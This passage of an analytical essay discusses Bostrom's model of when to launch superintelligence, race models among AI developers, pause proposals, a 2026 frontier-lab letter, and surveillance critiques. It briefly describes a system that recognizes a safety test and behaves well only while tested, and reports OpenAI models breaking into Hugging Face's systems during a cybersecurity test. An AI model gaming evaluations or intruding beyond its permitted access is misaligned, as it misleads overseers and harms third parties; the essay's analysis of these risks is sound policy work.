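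Bostrom recognizes this conflict and thinks justice favours launching sooner if society gives extra weight to the worst off, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often cannot wait. One objection is that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life, so the young have the stronger claim and society should wait longer. Bostrom answers that extra years seem worth little in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, many old people want those years. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

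This is a good reply to the idea of a full life, but it doesn't settle what the young should have to risk. Someone who is 20 now and dies in a failed launch at 29 would lose several decades of life that they could have expected without superintelligence.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom then adds features that the basic formula leaves out. Some people care less about a benefit the further off it is, which he represents with a discount rate of 3% a year. Life after a successful launch might also be better as well as longer. And few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, so he includes a moderate aversion to risk. His equations give these waits for the earlier example, in which a 50% risk falls by 10% a year:

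| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | 9.2 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 6.7 years |
| The same, with moderate risk aversion | about 8.5 years |

Discounting future years lengthens the wait before launch if superintelligence only extends life, because most of the added years are far away. If it also makes life much better, impatience for that better life shortens the wait.

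The best launch date changes more when the speed of safety research can vary. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use its abilities in their research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall": weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the old pace, and a long period with little improvement. The best time to wait is therefore just after the system becomes available, often for months or a few years. It can even be worth speeding up development to reach that stage sooner. In one case, where the system would normally be five years away, the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

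He also separates making a system safer from finding out how safe it is. In his testing model, nobody knows whether the initial risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and each is equally likely. Researchers repeatedly run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Leaving aside safety progress between tests, one pass would lower the average risk estimate from 50% to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is then to launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures.

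These figures assume that dangerous systems tend to fail the test. A system that recognized the test and behaved well only during it could pass every time, and the passes would make people launch sooner. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning rapid progress towards the capability followed by care, and perhaps a brief pause, before full deployment. The advice to pause is easier to accept than the advice to hurry, because a pause with the real system at hand is probably worth more than an equally long pause years earlier, whichever ethical view one takes. Hurrying to that point makes sense only if the windfall is large and people will stop to use it. Nobody can yet measure the windfall, so Bostrom assumed its size. If AI improves gradually, each new system may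 bring its own small windfall, which leaves less to gain by rushing to the last one. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### What the model leaves out

Better medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Readers discussing the paper online complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the progress of safety research in great detail. The omission matters because a good chance of longer lives without superintelligence would lower the expected number of deaths during any delay.

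Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is another reason to delay any pause as long as possible. Readers also asked about cryonics, the freezing of bodies for possible revival. He thinks there is some chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them.

Other readers objected that death is not the worst possible outcome, since a small group might make a superintelligence obey them and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. One answer was that rich people would have no economic use for servants once machines did everything better, but this doesn't rule out cruelty or a wish to dominate. The model gives a failed launch a value of zero further years, which is why launching can be worthwhile in the model even at such high risks. If some launches instead led to 1,400 years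 of misery, as bad as a successful future is good, launching now would beat never launching only if success were more likely than misery by about three percentage points. A 60% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of success would easily meet that condition, but not if half of those successes became misery. Bostrom made an exception to maxipok for such "hell" scenarios, and the timing model needs a similar one.

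The most common complaint was that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many also want their children to flourish and humanity to continue. Bostrom does consider love for relatives, but he argues that its effects roughly cancel out, since the old might accept a delay for their grandchildren and the young might accept haste for their grandparents. This argument leaves out concern for people not yet born. When readers pressed him, he answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. That is true, but people who care less about future generations than about the living can still care a great deal whether future generations exist.

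Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a longer wait before launch. One reader suggested letting people give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the worked example, this would reduce life expectancy from 910 years to 819 and allow a wait of about 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

The same reader compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with a plan to kill 97% of people for certain and give the survivors 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy is the same in both cases. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable and had shown only that launching raises life expectancy at any lower risk. He also saw a possible moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing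 technology to progress. Both replies are fair, but in making them Bostrom concedes that life expectancy alone is not enough to decide whether to launch.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, asks who has the right to take such a gamble. He proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone's would amount to a ban, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Häggström guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, though he has no survey to support this. The comparison with surgery supports his case, because surgeons need a patient's consent even when an operation would probably prolong the patient's life. But it also raises a problem for him, because a majority that chose to wait would be deciding for the sick and the old, many of whom would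 die before the launch.

Häggström is angrier that Bostrom published the person-affecting analysis first. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, and admits in a note at the head of an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it "might never get done". Häggström fears that policymakers will use the paper to justify racing ahead, while Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one view. Bostrom's defence is that his earlier papers mostly took the impersonal view, and that philosophers often work out what a single position implies. He doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it might deserve some delegates in a moral parliament. That justifies writing the paper but not acting on "swift to harbor", because the delegates for future people still have no comparable analysis to bargain with. *Astronomical Waste* compares risk with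 delay in general, but never works out how fast to develop superintelligence.

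## Rivalry and cooperation among AI developers

Bostrom's timing model has one decision-maker who picks the launch date for everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that in practice several companies and governments influence the date and nobody controls it. Each may launch sooner than it thinks wise because it expects a rival to launch even sooner.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

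Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, which gives it an expected payoff of just under *s* − Δ. If it holds back and lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Holding back is the better choice as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so that is how much safety the leader can afford:

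*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

A lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4, and so a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader tried to raise its safety level to 0.5, the second team could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.3. Winning this way would be worth almost 0.3 to it, compared with 0.25 for holding back.

Both teams would do better if they agreed on full safety. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the second team's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the second team could break the agreement, win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.8, and expect a payoff of almost 0.8. The leader can foresee this, so the agreement fails unless someone can enforce it.

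In the model, the team that is behind has the most to gain from cutting corners on safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency in an experiment. Enmity also matters in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rivalry between states. In that model, a moderately hostile state that has fallen behind will not use a risky technology until it catches up.

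### More rivals and more information

More teams usually increase the danger. The danger is also usually greater when teams know at least their own capabilities than when they don't. The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Capabilities that each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
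|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

If nobody knows who is ahead, a small cut in safety only slightly improves a team's chance of winning, and with two teams the gain isn't worth the extra risk. But a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it if skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and extra teams make a weak team less likely to win.

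Later models give similar results for close races but less pessimistic ones for the effects of information. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy can be the greater danger. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, and each can respond to what the other does. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold that rises steadily. When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can restrain themselves out of self-interest, because a disaster would end both firms' profits. In between, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. If the firms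 can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, restraint becomes harder, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

The two results conflict because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. They can use knowledge of a rival's progress to decide how much to skimp on safety, but not to check that the rival has kept a promise. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) supports the case for openness. When the risk is high, the firms in its model would stop if their rivals stopped, but when they can't monitor each other well, each keeps going in the hope that the other will quit first. AI companies make new choices every few months, so the later models describe them better.

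Self-interest is a weak safeguard, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when racing would make both firms' profits grow ten percentage points a year faster than pacing themselves, the firms prefer pacing together only if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 10% a year. Because they count only their own lost profits, they would accept risks that the public might find intolerable.

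### The unilateralist's curse

Developers who cared only about the common good could still cause a disaster by acting separately. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

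Suppose that *N* actors can each take some harmful step, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five actors each have a 10% chance of error, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one errs is 41%. When each can act alone, the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. AI companies' errors are probably not independent, since their researchers read the same papers and often move between companies. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 10%, but consulting one another would not help.

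Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone, which they call the "principle of conformity". People could share their evidence, act only if the benefits looked unusually large, or hold a vote. If three of the five had to agree, the chance of a wrong decision would fall from 41% to just under 1%.

An obvious drawback of deciding by majority vote is that lone dissenters are sometimes right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg, and that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. Who votes matters even more for AI. A vote among the leading developers would leave out anyone who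 had decided the technology was too dangerous to build, as well as the billions of people it would affect.

Requiring everyone's consent creates the reverse problem. If an agreement to slow down needs five parties to sign, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, it fails 41% of the time.

### A lead that someone can spend

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leading team can take full safety precautions once its lead is at least as large as the enmity between teams. This is one reason Bostrom wanted the leading project to be far ahead. In 2014 he hoped for a lead of many years, which would give the leader time for precautions. By 2026 he thought it was unclear who was ahead, and he put any lead at "a small number of months".

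Even a lead of a few months would be useful, because the leader could spend it on the early part of Bostrom's "safety windfall", though it would have to give up most of the progress he expects over the following year. A longer lead would allow more testing, but it would also leave one company or country with far more power than anyone else, and rivals might try to sabotage the leader or steal its work.

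### Making it matter less who wins

Lower enmity has the same effect as a longer lead. In the example above, halving *e* from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes a common good principle, under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in keeping with widely shared ethical ideals. A company could begin by promising to share any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year with everyone in the world. An early promise costs the company little, since hardly any company expects to earn that much.

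The promise is hard to rely on because it would become expensive only once a company had won, and by then it might be impossible to enforce. Rivals who foresaw this would have little reason to race less hard.

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) suggests that private companies should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) under government regulation and sell shares to investors all over the world. AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Bostrom compares this model with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project and with an international laboratory like CERN. Shareholding has the advantage that its laws and institutions already exist, and a country that owned part of the leading company would lose less if that company won the race to build AGI.

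Even if anyone could invest in an AI company, people with no savings couldn't buy shares, and money would determine who had a vote. Foreign owners would also have to trust the company's home government not to seize it. Dividends might do little to reduce the fear of military defeat, which probably accounts for much of the enmity between states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes that fear in its measure of the winner's advantage, which is higher when hostility is greater and when winning would bring military superiority sooner. Open investment therefore seems better suited to rivalry between companies, or between friendly countries, than to rivalry between the United States and China.

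### Ways to pause

Bostrom advises slowing down just before full deployment, but this requires someone able to do it. A frontrunner could pause alone, using up its lead. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. Today's leads are short, so such a pause would end quickly unless the competitor agreed to pause too.

A government could impose a longer moratorium, but if it exempted national security, research might move into military programmes, with less public oversight and a greater risk that a small group would use AI to seize power. Political hostility to AI could also prolong the moratorium after it stopped being useful. A government could instead permit AGI once it met safety standards. This sounds better in theory, but Bostrom doubts that officials could define the standards precisely enough.

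An international ban could also cover military work. If enforcement were weak, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Strict enforcement would stop development everywhere, so a temporary ban could become permanent, and the enforcers might acquire totalitarian powers. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited deal if American and Chinese projects are about equally advanced when dangerous systems are close. Both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

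The timing of a pause creates further problems. People who thought an early pause had been pointless might refuse a later one that they needed. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so AI could advance explosively when the pause ended.

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. He assigns no probability to any of them and mentions only a few possible side benefits. The list is useful to anyone designing a pause, but it doesn't show that pausing is more dangerous than continuing to race.

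### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter saying that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a slowdown now, but they asked the US government to support international work on the methods and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

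*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the day the letter was published, has 867 names and 267 anonymous signatories. Bostrom, who doesn't work for an AI company, is not among the names. A day later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

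The request fits Bostrom's advice well. Anyone who wants to hurry now and slow down later needs a reliable way to slow down, and it can be prepared without using up the public's patience on an early pause. Nate Soares, who wants a global ban on superintelligence, thought the letter understated the danger of extinction. Others wanted faster action. In September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws published a statement through the New York State Assembly (2026) calling on the companies to work together. The same month, Amodei argued for pacing frontier AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the idea.

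The question had become more urgent in July, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who argues that the danger is now so great that a company should stop developing more capable models even if it must do so alone, because this would make it easier for others to follow. Fudenberg and Koh's results give this some support, since restraint can benefit both firms when the risk is high enough. But Irving's argument depends on rivals seeing the same danger, and a rival that thought the risk was low would take the lead. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond prefers an agreement among American companies, with a narrow exemption from antitrust law and a procedure for coordinated delays. Such an agreement could start sooner than a treaty, but it would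 leave the rivalry with China unresolved.

### Surveillance and the question of who decides

Agreements among a few large companies would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe if many people could build something equally dangerous. If a thousand groups each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. Bostrom considers such cases in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. As an example, he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a few common materials.

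Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology a catastrophe becomes almost certain unless civilization has much stronger policing and global governance than it has now. At the extreme, he imagines that everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers respond to signs of danger. He acknowledges that a despotic government could abuse such a system, but thinks a sufficiently vulnerable world might need it to survive.

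Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Bostrom's institute, and Luke Kemp criticized this kind of reasoning in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They objected that a small, unrepresentative group of researchers has been deciding what counts as a catastrophe for humanity and what people should sacrifice to prevent it. Talk of an emergency also tends to help whoever is asking for exceptional powers. The philosopher Émile P. Torres adds that if enough future lives are at stake, almost any harm to people alive today can look worthwhile.

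In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) makes a similar charge against the companies. He calls talk of superintelligence an "apparatus of power" that presents AI developers as humanity's reluctant guardians and distracts from workplace surveillance and automated weapons. In his view, this role conveniently requires huge investment, little regulation and leaving decisions to a few people.

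The 2026 letter only partly fits that description, because the signatories asked a government for ways to slow down their own companies. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Critics have also warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A rule can protect these companies even if it also reduces the danger, so their interest in such rules is a reason to examine the details closely.

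The critics' case doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, and Cremer and Kemp don't claim that it is. Mowshowitz accepts that pacing AI would give some group the power to steer it, but doing nothing would also leave the decision with a few people, the executives of the leading companies. Some remedies are much easier to defend than others. Inspectors at the largest data centres would watch a few powerful organizations, and a legislature could end the inspections if they proved useless. Constant surveillance of everyone would be much harder to end, because the people in charge could use it against anyone who tried.
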